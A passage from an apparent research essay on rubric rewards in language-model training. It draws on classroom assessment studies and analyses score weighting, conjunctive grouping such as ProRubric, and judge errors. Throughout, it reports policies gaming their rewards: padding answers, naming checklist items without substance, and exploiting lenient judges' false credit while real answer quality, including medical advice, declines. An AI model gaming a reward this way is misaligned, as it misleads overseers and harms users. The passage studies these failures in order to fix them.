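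One criterion for the journey essay was drawing a general lesson from the trip. Many students added one at the end as an afterthought, such as never to do anything that will get you in trouble. Goodrich Andrade calls some of these attempts to meet the rubric "clunky", but she thinks the students were learning about writing by making them. She also saw more careful attention to characters, action and paragraphing in their essays. We can't tell from the average gain of half a point how much came from this care and how much from the added lessons.

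The meta-analysis has the same limitation. Its measure of academic performance combines whatever scores each study reported, mostly for writing tasks but also for others such as mathematical reasoning and online discussion. The team looked at eleven factors that might explain the differences between studies, including students' ages and the number of criteria, but not at whether researchers had scored the work with the rubric they taught. The 0.45 figure therefore probably mixes gains on practiced criteria with gains on independent measures, in unknown proportions.

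The same problem affects the alternative Hillocks prefers. He advised a high school near Chicago that taught ninth graders to support arguments with evidence and answer objections. He reports that the students improved by more than 1.2 standard deviations over the year. Raters did not know which papers came from the start of the year, but Hillocks supplied their scoring guide, which focused on the skills taught in the course. A year of ordinary schooling may also explain some of the improvement.

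A gain on a taught rubric can still be valuable. Students who learn to support claims with evidence have learned something useful, even if their teacher scores them on exactly that. The gain's value depends on how well the rubric represents good writing, which the scores can't measure.

### Wiggins's check

*Making Assessment Meaningful* reports a rule of thumb, suggested by the assessment specialist Grant Wiggins, that if a student can score high on all the criteria and still perform poorly, the criteria are wrong. For example, if the criteria for an analytical essay are organization, mechanics and accuracy, an essay could do well on all three and still fail in its purpose because it has no new idea or insight to affect the reader.

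Sadler's test for a sufficient list of criteria has a similar second half. When a rubric fails, Wiggins thinks the teacher should look for better criteria, while Sadler concludes that no list will be sufficient for every work. A developer can use the check without settling that disagreement, since a rubric that fails it needs attention either way. The Texas criteria fail it, at least as applied in the state's sample papers. So do the medical rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues used, if the judges who preferred the untrained model's answers were right.

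Wiggins's check can miss a rubric that penalizes good work. Vicki Spandel, who trains teachers in assessment, once used a writing rubric that measured sentence fluency by counting complex and compound sentences. She says in *Making Assessment Meaningful* that Hemingway "wouldn't have gotten very far" with it. The rubric could pass the check if everything that scored well on it were good, but it would still penalize excellent work in a plain style. It has since been revised 12 times and now considers how sentences sound.

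In a school, someone has to imagine or come across a bad essay that meets every criterion. Training a policy on a rubric can turn up such cases, because the policy keeps producing answers that score higher, and people can then read the best-scoring ones. Good writing that the rubric scores low is harder to find this way, because the policy learns not to produce it. A policy trained on Spandel's old rubric, for example, would stop writing short, plain sentences.

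### How a policy differs from a student

The policy usually doesn't see the rubric, because only the judge reads it. A teacher can explain to a student what a criterion means and why it matters. The policy gets a great deal of practice and scoring, but not the explanation that Jonsson and colleagues found in most successful classrooms.

Self-reward is a partial exception, because the model reads the rubric when it acts as judge. When one model learns both to judge and to answer, as at DeepSeek, practice in judging might affect how it writes, much as self-assessment might affect a student. The first stage of Constitutional AI, in which a model criticizes and rewrites its own drafts, is closer to what the successful classrooms did. The evidence from schools therefore supports training on critique and revision more than training on scores alone.

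Students also have aims of their own, such as amusing a friend, saying something true or just finishing. A student who writes a five-paragraph essay for a state test may know that it is a formula and write quite differently in a letter. A model in training has only its earlier habits and any penalty on drifting from them. These can preserve much of its earlier behavior, but if a careless answer scores higher than a careful one, the update still favors the careless one, whether or not the model would call it careless when asked.

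Models also get far more feedback than students do. Students in the 2001 experiment wrote three essays over a school year, while the medical policy of Mahmoud and colleagues learned from about a million scored answers. Those answers came in groups of sixteen for each question, so the policy could learn which versions scored better, a comparison students don't get on their assignments.

Finally, a state test reaches students through teachers, who may ignore it, soften it or take it further than the state intended, as the school with the kindergarten plan did. In training, the scores change the model directly, with no one in between to notice that a requirement is silly.

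### Which findings carry over

Findings about how people write and apply rubrics should carry over to models most directly, because they don't depend on who is learning. One example is Mabry's point that agreement between scorers favors easily judged qualities such as spelling. Gaebler and colleagues had good reasons for requiring judgeable items, but this requirement similarly favors the easily judged parts of a constitution. The Texas sample papers also suggest that the decisions of whoever applies a criterion can matter more than its wording.

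Superficial compliance should also carry over to models. Students earned easy points by adding a lesson to the end of an essay because the rubric asked for one, and Mahmoud and colleagues' policy earned them by adding safety disclaimers without giving safer advice. Texas teachers and the medical policy also arrived at the same strategy of writing more. A rubric that leaves out the substance of an answer gives both students and models less help with it. The science rubrics in Jonsson and colleagues' review are roughly parallel to Gunjal and colleagues' experiments, where the policy did somewhat worse when the model writing the rubrics had not seen a good reference answer.

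Narrowing is probably stronger in models than in students. Hillocks found it even though teachers could resist the test and students had other subjects and other readers. A model trained on a rubric has neither protection unless the developer builds one in, and it gets far more feedback. It can also find by chance a trick that no student would think of, and training then reinforces it. A strong penalty on drift, a short training run or a varied set of prompts would weaken this effect, so stronger narrowing is not certain.

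The size of the benefit in schools should not carry over to models. The 0.45 figure comes from students who could read the criteria and often discussed them, checked their drafts and revised. It doesn't measure how much a policy would gain from scores alone. Evidence that rubrics improve policies has to come from experiments on models, such as those by Gunjal and colleagues and Viswanathan and colleagues, which showed gains on some measures.

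Explanations that depend on students' motives don't transfer to models either. Torrance's students pursue the criteria because they want to pass, and some may come to see all education as meeting criteria in order to pass. A model can learn to write to the criteria without wanting to pass or knowing that the criteria exist. Studies of students can't show whether it also learns a broader habit of doing only what earns a reward.

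Messick's warning about washback, the effect of a test on teaching, by contrast, applies less to models than to schools. He argues that washback, good or bad, can't establish whether a test is valid, because too many uncontrolled variables affect what happens in a classroom. For example, a gifted teacher may get good results under a bad test. He recommends examining the test itself, especially how authentic and direct it is. Developers should do that too, but unlike schools, they can also control most of the variables. They can train copies of one policy on two versions of a rubric and keep everything else the same, as Gaebler and colleagues did with different weights. If the copies differ consistently over several runs, the change in the rubric is the likely cause.

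## Are values lost through missing criteria or through the way scores are added?

A developer can also keep every criterion in a rubric and change only how the scores are combined. Comparing the results helps to settle a disagreement about why some medical models gain rubric points while their answers get worse. Mahmoud and colleagues suspected that the cause was the rubrics, which list few of the faults an answer can have. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes much of the problem to the weighted sum, because points for easy items can make up for missing important advice.

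The two explanations call for different fixes. If values are lost because the rubric omits them, developers need to add the missing criteria. But if the way scores are added is the cause, a value can be in the rubric with a large weight and still be lost.

### Written weights and effective weights

An examiner may give an essay 40 percent of the marks, but if every candidate gets the same mark for it, the essay has no effect on who comes first. Brennan (2016), in *Nominal Weights in Multivariate Generalizability Theory*, distinguishes the nominal weights that an examiner chooses from effective weights. A component's effective weight is its share of the variance of the total score. For two components a and b,

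$$e_a=\frac{w_a^2\sigma_a^2+w_aw_b\,\sigma_{ab}}{w_a^2\sigma_a^2+w_b^2\sigma_b^2+2w_aw_b\,\sigma_{ab}}$$

Here w is a nominal weight, σ² is a variance, and σ_ab is the covariance of the two scores, which is positive if they tend to rise together and negative if one tends to rise as the other falls. With more components, the numerator includes a's covariance with each of the others.

A yes-or-no criterion that a fraction p of answers meet has variance p(1 − p). Suppose a rubric gives 5 points for not inventing test results, which is true of 99 percent of the policy's answers, and 1 point for using headings, which is true of half of them. If the two are independent, the honesty item contributes 5² × 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.2475 to the variance of the total score, and the headings item contributes 1² × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The honesty item has 83 percent of the written weight but slightly less than half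 of the effective weight.

GRPO's small groups make the difference larger. In a group of eight, the chance that all the answers meet the honesty item is 0.99⁸, or about 92 percent, and when they all do, the item has no effect on how they compare. The same happens with the headings item in fewer than 1 percent of groups. In most groups, therefore, headings alone determine which answers training reinforces.

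Honesty still has some protection in this example. An answer that invents a result loses five points, more than headings can add back. If such answers became more common, the honesty item's influence would grow. At 90 percent compliance, it would contribute 2.25 to the variance, nine times as much as headings. A criterion that only 1 percent of answers meet has the same variance as one that 99 percent meet, but it is a bigger problem because in 92 percent of groups no answer shows the desired behavior, so training has nothing to reinforce.

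Covariance between criteria can completely cancel a criterion's written weight. Suppose half of the answers are complete, which earns 2 points, and half are concise, which earns 1. Only a quarter of the concise answers are complete, compared with three quarters of the long ones. Concise answers then average 1 + 2 × 0.25 = 1.5 points, and long ones average 2 × 0.75 = 1.5. The effective weight of conciseness is zero, although the rubric gives it a third of the points. If even fewer concise answers were complete, and the long ones stayed the same, the effective weight would be negative and training would tend to make answers longer.

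Variance can also come from errors in marking. In Brennan's example, an exam has 100 multiple-choice questions and four free-response questions, and the multiple-choice part is assigned 60 percent of the score range. That part accounts for 58 percent of the variance in candidates' underlying ability, but the free-response questions produce about two thirds of the error. *RAR^2* similarly splits the variation in a rubric criterion's scores into stable differences between answers and noise in the judge's marks for a single answer. If a judge marks a criterion almost at random, its scores vary a lot, so it can dominate the scores in a group even though the policy learns nothing from it.

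### Shifting weight during training

Many of the weights people assign to criteria have no effect at the start of training, because all of a model's answers to a prompt get the same mark on those criteria. In *Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally*, Tyagi, Guo and colleagues (2026) had two models answer 1,300 prompts several times each, then had a judge mark every answer on every criterion. The prompts came from HealthBench and from a collection of questions about images. Between 17 and 26 percent of the criteria were met by every answer to the same prompt, and another 20 to 33 percent were met by none. Even among the highest-weighted criteria, about half gave no signal. The assigned weights were essentially uncorrelated with how much the marks varied between answers.

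This may help explain why careful weighting sometimes makes little difference. *RUBAS* (2026), which trains AI agents to act safely, compared weights that a judge chose for each task with one fixed set for all tasks. For all three models, the two methods' safety scores differed by at most 3 points, slightly in favor of the fixed weights.

Tyagi and colleagues' method, POW3R, adjusts the weights after each pass through the data. Within limits, it raises the weight of criteria on which a policy's answers differ and lowers the weight of those on which they don't. The total weight of each category, such as truthfulness, stays the same. POW3R did better in 24 of 30 comparisons and matched the performance of ordinary rubric training in 2.5 to 4 times fewer steps.

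*Focal Reward* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shifts weight toward the criteria the policy does badly on. The method estimates P, how fully the better answers in a group already satisfy a criterion, and multiplies that criterion's weight by roughly (1 − P)². With equal starting weights, a criterion at P = 0.4 ends up with 144 times the weight of one at P = 0.95. In one example, a user asks for role play in the first person. Fixed weights favored a fluent, detailed answer in the wrong person, while the adjusted weights favored one that followed the instruction.

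The results don't show that such a steep formula leaves well-satisfied criteria unprotected. With a seven-billion-parameter policy trained on general requests, the pass rate on hard criteria was 47.4 percent, compared with 39.2 percent under fixed weights, while the rate on easy criteria was almost the same (88.2 percent compared with 88.6). The formula probably helps protect easy criteria because it restores a criterion's weight if performance on it slips. Answers averaged 1,083 tokens, compared with 1,351 under fixed weights and 463 for the untrained model. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026), which borrows a statistical method that test designers use to estimate the difficulty of questions, also reports shorter answers than ordinary GRPO in all 12 comparisons. Some of the length that rubric training adds may therefore come from fixed weights.

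Raising a weight has limits. *CompoWorld* (2026) also gives more weight to requirements that answers often miss, but it notes that a requirement gives no signal when every sampled answer fails it. *MetaRubric* (2026) notes that a criterion written for one prompt produces too few errors to adjust its weight reliably. It therefore pools criteria that play the same role, and it limits the adjustments so that they change the emphasis without changing the rubric's priorities.

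All these methods can restore the influence of a neglected criterion, but only if the rubric mentions it, because otherwise there is no weight to adjust.

### Trading one criterion for another

Even a criterion with a large effective weight can fail to protect a value, because when scores are added, an answer can make up for failing that criterion with points from others. Assessment specialists call this compensation. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* includes parts of a 32-item rubric for answering someone who has neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. An answer earns 10 points for listing concrete warning signs that need urgent care. It earns 8 for stating that the pain followed a car accident, which the user has just said, and 7 for mentioning whiplash or muscle strain as common injuries. An answer that does the last two but omits the warning signs therefore scores five points more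 than one that lists the warning signs but does neither of the others.

Examiners who can't accept such trades use a conjunctive pass rule, under which a candidate has to pass every part. In the British driving test, one dangerous fault means failure, however well the candidate does on the rest of the test. The rule can also fail competent candidates, because marking errors accumulate across parts. If an exam has five parts and a competent candidate has a 95 percent chance of passing each, the chance of passing all five is only 77 percent.

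*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* applies the rule within groups of criteria. If q is 1 when an answer complies with a criterion and 0 when it doesn't, and W is the total weight of group k, the reward is

$$\tilde R=\frac{\sum_k W_k\prod_{i\in k}q_i}{\sum_k W_k}$$

The product is 1 only if the answer meets every criterion in the group. Compared with a sum, it therefore gives much less reward for meeting an easy criterion in isolation and much more for meeting the last one missing from a nearly complete answer. Suppose a group has five equally weighted criteria, and the policy never meets the fifth but meets each of the others half the time, independently. Learning to always meet the fifth would add 20 percent of the group's weight under a sum, but only about 6 percent under the product. If the policy met each of the other four 95 percent of the time, the same improvement would add 81 percent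 under the product.

The team's full method, ProRubric, has a language model sort the criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of a consultation. For the accident question, the groups are recognizing an emergency (59 points), possible causes (118), the tests to expect (36) and clear communication (20). The model then rewrites each group as a short description with a failure clause, which names a flaw that reduces the group's score to zero however good the rest is. For instance, the emergency group earns nothing if the answer presents the situation as non-urgent. The judge gives one verdict on each description. The method limits how much strengths can offset failures but doesn't prevent it, because the groups' points still add together.

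### Higher coverage, worse advice

The team trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on medical prompts from the *RubricHub* collection with GRPO, using eight answers per prompt, 300 steps and three separate runs. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which was not the training judge, then gave each policy two scores on HealthBench. Rubric coverage uses criteria written for the particular conversation, the same kind as in training. Appropriateness uses a separate set of criteria that physicians agreed on and that were not used in training, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's judgments agree with those of physicians nearly as well as physicians agree with one another (0.62 against 0.65 on HealthBench's own measure).

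When the reward was a weighted sum, coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Most of the fall came early. In a repeat run tested at intervals, appropriateness dropped from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 steps.

The problem is clearest with the shortest prompts. The trained policy answered "My baby has a fever" with 10,890 characters and failed both physician criteria for the case. Under one of them, a referral should not be so wordy that it could distract the user from seeking care. The ProRubric policy met both criteria, though its 5,277-character reply was still long for a worried parent.

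The team then tried other rewards and settings to see which would prevent the loss:

| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Weighted sum, response limit halved | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Weighted sum, new weights | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
| Same criteria in conjunctive groups | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
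| Same criteria, one score for the whole list | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |

Halving the length limit shortened answers by 42 percent, from 11,700 characters to 6,800, but made them hardly more appropriate, so length alone doesn't explain the loss. A policy can still make a referral hard to find in the shorter answers.

The new weights tripled the points for critical criteria, gave none for formatting items or duplicates, and penalized needless tests, but they did not help at all. Changing weights worked better for Gaebler and colleagues, whose models imitated answers from a fixed set instead of training with GRPO. Another result suggests that this difference matters. Appropriateness rose to 66.3 when the team trained the model to imitate answers released with *RubricHub*, each the best of six by rubric score. Using a rubric to select good answers seems much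 safer than training a policy to maximize its rubric score for hundreds of steps.

A stronger penalty for drifting from the original model raised appropriateness to 49.3, but coverage was then less than two points above the untrained model's. The penalty preserved the old behavior mainly by keeping the policy from learning.

Only the changes to how the criteria were combined raised appropriateness while the policy kept learning. The result was the same with Qwen3-8B, a model twice as large. A judge from a different company gave much lower scores throughout but ranked the policies in nearly the same order.

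### Testing a reward before training

A developer can detect much of the bad incentive without training anything. The team took the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical questions, edited them in ways that resemble what trained policies do, and recorded how much each reward changed, in points out of 100.

| Edit | Weighted sum | Conjunctive groups | One score for the list | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
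| Name a checklist item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +1.4 | +2.2 |
| Name only the topic | −0.4 | +0.6 | −1.7 | −3.8 |
| Add a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −4.5 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −1.2 | −2.2 |
| Paraphrase | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 | +1.0 |

Paraphrasing should not change the score, so a change of about one point is probably noise. Under the weighted sum, adding the name of a relevant item raises the score by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important recommendation barely lowers it, so an answer that does both still scores much higher. Conjunctive grouping removes the gain from naming, as expected from the formula.

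However, none of the rewards strongly penalizes deleting the key advice. Even ProRubric takes off only 2.2 points. Its advantage over the weighted sum seems to come mostly from not rewarding superficial additions and from penalizing unsafe ones, rather than from penalizing the loss of the main recommendation. A developer who wants to protect a particular value could run the same check by removing the sentence that expresses it from a good answer. If the reward barely changes, training won't do much to preserve that value.

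### Why some subjects suffer more

The team repeated the experiment in science, dialogue and writing. They compared the subjects on four general criteria: whether an answer deals with the main request first, suits the user's situation, contains only helpful material, and separates what is known from what is uncertain. The last two columns show how the summed reward changed when the team edited the untrained model's answers.

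| Subject | Untrained score | Change with weighted sum | Change with ProRubric | Reward for naming an item | Reward for adding unrequested substance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 50.0 | −28.9 | −15.6 | +7.3 | +22.7 |
| Science | 52.2 | −11.2 | −3.7 | −0.8 | +10.8 |
| Dialogue | 45.6 | −7.1 | −0.3 | +2.4 | +17.9 |
| Writing | 38.9 | +16.0 | +24.3 | +1.3 | +18.9 |

Answers worsened most in medicine, where empty mentions also earned the most credit. Science criteria often require a derivation, and merely naming one doesn't meet them, so the policy had to add real material. This did less harm but still made answers less focused.

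This helps explain why judges without a rubric disagreed about the science answers. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the trained policy in 262 of 300 comparisons. Yet at most 1 percent of the answers it preferred passed its own test for containing only helpful material, compared with 35 to 42 percent of the untrained model's answers. When comparing whole answers, it treated completeness as worth the extra length, but the other judge didn't.

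Writing improved under every reward the team tried, and they call the reason an open question. Adding extra material to the untrained model's writing made the judge much more likely to call the answer redundant, so extra material isn't harmless in this subject. Writing may have improved because the untrained model scored lowest there and had the most to gain. Differences between the rubrics may matter too. The science rubrics averaged 7.5 criteria and included negative weights, while the others had 27 to 32 criteria, all with positive weights. With only four subjects, the experiment can't separate the effect of the task from the effect of the rubric's design.

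Focused answers score lower when the task calls for breadth. On a benchmark that asks for surveys of research, ProRubric scored 61.1, below the weighted sum's 62.9, because ProRubric's answers tended to leave out minor cases.

### When strict rules backfire

Some criteria should count only if another holds. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example that an answer shouldn't receive full credit for using evidence if its facts are wrong. Likewise, a penalty for omitting a medical disclaimer should apply only if the answer gives medical advice. Adding up the scores ignores these conditions. The team calls the result false credit propagation, and it can happen even if the judge marks each criterion correctly.

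Giving no credit for a criterion whose condition fails is an obvious fix, but it scored lower than a plain sum when Lv and colleagues tested it with a seven-billion-parameter Qwen policy. It averaged 64.0 on medical, writing and legal benchmarks, compared with 66.4 for the sum. Huang and colleagues tested two other strict rules, one that applies vetoes and one that emphasizes the weakest criterion. Both rules averaged lower than fixed weights on all three models the team trained.

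Judges' errors are a likely reason. Under a strict rule, one mistaken verdict can wipe out credit for everything that depends on it, as in the five-part exam. Lv and colleagues therefore reduce credit gradually. If p is the judge's estimate that a criterion holds and q is the probability that its condition holds, the adjusted estimate is

$$\hat q=p\,\bigl(q+(1-q)\lambda\bigr)$$

where λ is the share of credit that survives if the condition fails. They set λ to 0.2 for a strong condition and 0.6 for a weak one. Suppose the judge is 90 percent sure that an answer uses evidence well but only 20 percent sure that its facts are right. A sum counts 0.9 of the credit and a strict rule with a yes-or-no cutoff counts none. With a strong condition, the gradual rule counts 0.9 × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 0.32.

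This version averaged 72.6. On 300 human-labeled cases, it kept 65 percent of the credit that answers deserved, while the strict rule kept 23 percent. In a blind comparison, evaluators preferred its answers to those from the plain sum in 73 percent of non-tied pairs. But they judged how well the answers fit the rubric, so the result provides little evidence about values outside it.

In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, giving credit for a group of criteria only when all of them were met worked better than adding up separate scores, even though strict rules failed elsewhere. One difference is that its judge gave a single verdict on each group as a whole, so errors on separate items had less chance to multiply. Strictness may not have been what helped, since a version of ProRubric with four levels of credit per group did about as well as the all-or-nothing one (36.3 against 36.8 for appropriateness).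 Strictness can also remove the differences in reward that a model learns from. When the team merged all the criteria into one group, all eight answers received the same reward in about two thirds of the sets.

### How much each explanation accounts for

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* shows that adding scores causes part of the loss in medicine. Appropriateness fell by 28.1 points under the weighted sum. Grouping the same criteria conjunctively recovered 8.9 of those points, or 32 percent, and the other two methods recovered about 38 percent. With the larger model, grouping recovered about 35 percent and the other two methods recovered roughly half.

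Grouping is the fairest test of aggregation, because the other methods can bring in standards that the original rubric lacked. ProRubric's failure clauses name new faults, and a judge that gives one score for a whole list of criteria can use its own sense of a good answer. In the editing test, that judge took off 4.5 points for an unnecessary high-risk test, although no criterion forbade one. Some of the apparent benefit of better aggregation may therefore come from filling gaps in the rubric.

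The team also tested whether values are lost because criteria are missing, though they report this only in an appendix. They added one criterion to every rubric, requiring the response to answer the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking. The table gives the resulting appropriateness scores.

| | Weighted sum | One score for the list | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original criteria | 26.0 | 36.7 | 36.8 |
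| With the added criterion | 34.2 | 44.1 | 43.1 |

When scores were still summed, adding the missing criterion recovered 8.2 points, nearly as many as grouping did. Combining the added criterion with ProRubric recovered 17.1 points, or 61 percent of the loss. Values are therefore lost partly through missing criteria and partly through the way scores are added, and the gains from the two repairs mostly add together.

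Ryu and colleagues had much less success when they added two general criteria to medical rubrics. Weight may explain the difference. The criterion in this experiment had as much weight as an average ProRubric group, about 58 points for the accident question, while the separate items quoted earlier have 7 to 10. The experiment may overstate the benefit, though, because the added criterion requires almost the same thing as the physicians' criteria used to measure the result. The training judge also applied the criterion poorly. DeepSeek-V4-Pro rated about half of a sample of the judge's failing marks on the untrained model's answers as unjustified.

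The harm depends on two features of the reward together: summing the scores rewards each extra item, and no criterion penalizes what the extra items do to the answer. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* notes that no criterion forbids burying the main advice under unrequested material, so this is an unlisted fault of the kind Mahmoud and colleagues described. A heavy penalty for it would reduce the gain from padding even if scores were still summed. Conjunctive grouping leaves the fault unlisted but removes much of the reward for padding, so the policy has less incentive to bury the advice.

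More than a third of the loss remains after both repairs. Even with the added criterion, ProRubric's answers are three times as long as the untrained model's. ProRubric still adds its groups' scores together, so a policy can raise its score by covering one more stage of the consultation, even when a parent only needs to know whether to call a doctor.

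## Does the model learn the written criterion or the judge's reading of it?

Changes to a rubric's criteria, or to the way their scores combine, reach the policy only through the judge's marks. Write c for the correct mark on a criterion, 1 if it holds and 0 if not, and g for the mark the judge gives. The judge's error is e = g − c. If all the weights are positive and sum to W, the reward is

$$R=\frac{1}{W}\sum_k w_k c_k+\frac{1}{W}\sum_k w_k e_k$$

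The reward is the score a perfect judge would give plus the error from the judge's mistakes. A policy can raise its reward through either part, and training reinforces both equally. Random mistakes mostly cancel out. But if the judge tends to mark a criterion as met whenever an answer mentions its subject, each extra subject increases the error, and the policy learns to mention more of them. The policy is therefore trained on the rubric as that particular judge applies it.

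### When new credit is a mistake

Mahmoud and colleagues measured how much of a policy's progress came from the second sum. Every 25 training steps they tested the policy on 300 prompts it had not trained on. They looked only at criteria that the training judge credited now but had not credited at the previous test, and asked their panel of three stronger models to mark the same answers. The exploitation rate is

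$$\frac{\text{weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel models reject}}{\text{weight of all newly credited criteria}}$$

If the policy gains credit for criteria worth 5, 3 and 2 points, and the whole panel rejects only the 5-point credit, the exploitation rate is 5/10, or 50 percent. This measure is conservative, because a credit doesn't count as exploitation if even one panel member accepts it. The rate also varies somewhat by chance, because a policy may include a fact in one test and omit it in the next.

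With GPT-4o-mini, the weak judge, the exploitation rate rose from 39 to 65 percent in medicine and from 63 to 75 percent in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, the strong judge, it stayed between 15 and 21 percent in medicine and between 19 and 28 percent in science, with no upward trend. The weak judge was the same fixed model throughout, so the rise came from changes in the policy's answers, probably because real improvements became harder to find while the judge's mistakes remained easy to trigger. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters earned more real credit than the original 7-billion-parameter policy, but their exploitation rates also started near 39 percent and rose by about 25 points.

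The HealthBench score of the medical policy trained with the weak judge rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. Its training reward kept rising until almost the end, so a developer watching only the reward would have had no reason to stop training.

An ordinary accuracy test would not have predicted such a large difference between the judges. Mahmoud and colleagues compared both judges with medical experts' marks on a fixed set of answers from other models. The strong judge scored 80.2 and the weak one 76.3, where 100 is perfect agreement. Once a policy was training against the judges, the amount of new credit they gave by mistake differed threefold.

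The direction of a judge's errors also affects what a policy learns. The policy may learn to state a point more plainly when the judge wrongly refuses credit, but it learns that it can stop short of meeting the criterion when the judge wrongly grants it. On the medical criteria, GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited 10.3 percent and wrongly refused 6.8 percent. In science, the figures were 19.8 and 4.4 percent. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, found a stronger tilt toward wrongly granting credit in Claude Haiku 4.5. Zhu constructed short science answers in which each of ten checklist items was either present or absent, often with a sentence on the same subtopic in place of an absent item. The judge accepted 10.4 percent of the absent items but rejected only 0.1 percent of those present.

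The judge's errors in Zhu's experiment were also concentrated, with five of the 130 checklist items accounting for 25 of the 85 errors. A developer who knows only that the judge is 95 percent accurate would not know which criteria a policy could get credit for without meeting.

### Three recurring errors

Mahmoud and colleagues sorted the criteria that the training judges wrongly credited into three types. One medical criterion requires an answer to say that plasma volume rises more than red cell mass during pregnancy, and that this dilutes the blood. The invented answers below show how each type of error could occur with that criterion.

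| Error | Share of cases | Answer that wrongly earns credit |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a requirement | 36.0% | "Plasma volume rises more than red cell mass." |
| Treating something implied as stated | 34.6% | "Mild anemia is common in pregnancy and usually harmless." |
| Matching too loosely | 29.4% | "The body makes more blood during pregnancy." |

The first answer leaves out the dilution. The second mentions a likely consequence, and the judge infers the cause. The third is on the right subject but doesn't make the required claim.

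Stricter instructions alone probably won't prevent these errors. The judges already had instructions to refuse credit if any part of a criterion was unmet, yet their most common mistake was giving credit when an answer met only one of two required parts. The weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both and barely changed during training. The team concludes that the errors reflect a general difficulty in checking answers against rubrics, not the weaknesses of one model.

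In about a sixth of the cases, the answer made the main claim but lacked the reason, contrast or qualification that the criterion also required. A judge that passes such answers treats "recommends rest and explains why" as if it were only "recommends rest". A developer who wrote the criterion to teach a model to give reasons would get a model that makes recommendations but may not explain them.

### Measuring distance from the written criteria

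Mahmoud and colleagues also tried putting the rubric in the policy's prompt. The panel scored the untrained medical model 0.75 with the rubric and 0.25 without it. Without the rubric in the prompt, training with the weak judge never raised the score above 0.38. The model could already meet most of the criteria when they were in its prompt, and training taught it to do only a small part of this without them.

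The team used the difference to measure what the policy was learning. At each test, the policy writes answers with the rubric in view, and the researchers calculate how probable the policy finds those same answers with and without it. If ℓ is the average log-probability per token, the "self-internalization gap" is

$$\Delta=\ell_{\text{without rubric}}-\ell_{\text{with rubric}}$$

The gap is normally negative, and it approaches zero as the policy's ordinary answers become more like those it would write after reading the criteria. Within each training run, the gap closely tracked the panel's score, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. It kept closing until the end under the strong judge, but under the weak judge it stopped closing partway through, and in some runs began to widen, while the training reward kept rising.

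This is the most direct evidence on whether a policy learns the written criterion or the judge's reading of it. Under a weak judge, the policy learned some of both, and mostly the judge's reading in the later stages. The test measures only how closely the answers resemble ones written to the rubric, so it can't show whether a policy has acquired a value that extends beyond these criteria.

### Severity and halo

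Researchers who study examinations have long known that two markers can rank essays alike and still give very different grades. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) applied their methods to 12 language models, which scored 977 practice essays for Brazil's national secondary school exam on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The most lenient judge, Llama 3.3, averaged 30 points above the human scores, and the harshest, Claude Sonnet 4.6, averaged 189 points below them, a difference of 219 points. Yet all 12 judges' scores had correlations with the human scores between 0.47 and 0.56, so a developer choosing a judge by correlation would not notice the difference.

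Trained human markers differ much less in severity than the judges do. On four sets of English essays, the two human markers differed on average by about 1 percent of the score range, while the gap between the harshest and most lenient judges was 15 to 33 percent. Comparing the extremes of 11 judges with a single pair of people exaggerates the contrast, but on a measure that allows for this, the judges' severity was still 8 to 15 times as variable as the markers'.

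A judge that is consistently harsh or lenient does less damage in training than in an exam. If it takes 100 points off every answer, GRPO removes the penalty when it subtracts the group's average. With yes-or-no criteria, however, a very lenient or very harsh judge may credit every answer in the group or none of them, and the criterion then has no influence on the update. Two judges, or two versions of the same judge, can therefore give the same written rubric different effective weights. Scores fell by an average of 133 points between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, and all five version changes that Sunkavalli tested shifted severity by more than chance would explain.

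Halo is a different fault, in which a marker's overall impression of a piece of work affects the marks for its separate qualities. If halo were strong enough, a rubric with thirty criteria would measure little more than one overall impression, and a developer who raised the weight on honesty would mostly be rewarding polish. Sunkavalli's planned comparison suggested that judges might show more halo than trained people, but it used different essays and scoring scales for the two groups. When both scored the same English essays on the same qualities, no judge showed more halo than the more affected of the two human markers. Sunkavalli considers the question unresolved, but there is no credible evidence that judges show more halo than trained markers. Asking for each quality's score in a separate session roughly halved the halo.

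Repeating the scoring several times and averaging the results made a judge more consistent, but not much closer to the human scores.

### Changes of meaning that judges miss

A judge that always gives the same mark is consistent but useless, so Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, tested both whether judges ignored changes in form and whether they noticed changes in meaning. They made small edits to scientific claims. Some edits changed only the form, while others made the claim go further beyond its evidence. Three people who did not know which version had been edited decided whether the meaning had changed. The team then set a cutoff for each of seven judges so that its verdict stayed the same for at least 90 percent of the edits that should not matter.

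At those settings, the judges kept the same verdict for 94.5 percent of the harmless edits on average, but changed it for only 31.9 percent of the edits that altered the meaning. The examples in the table are invented.

| Edit | Example | Judges changed their verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger quantifier | "some patients" becomes "most patients" | 44.5% |
| Extension to a related area | "for colds" becomes "for colds and flu" | 44.5% |
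| Condition removed | "if the kidneys are healthy" disappears | 37.9% |
| One observation made general | "shortened the illness" becomes "shortens the illness" | 35.8% |
| Wider population | "young adults" becomes "adults" | 29.9% |
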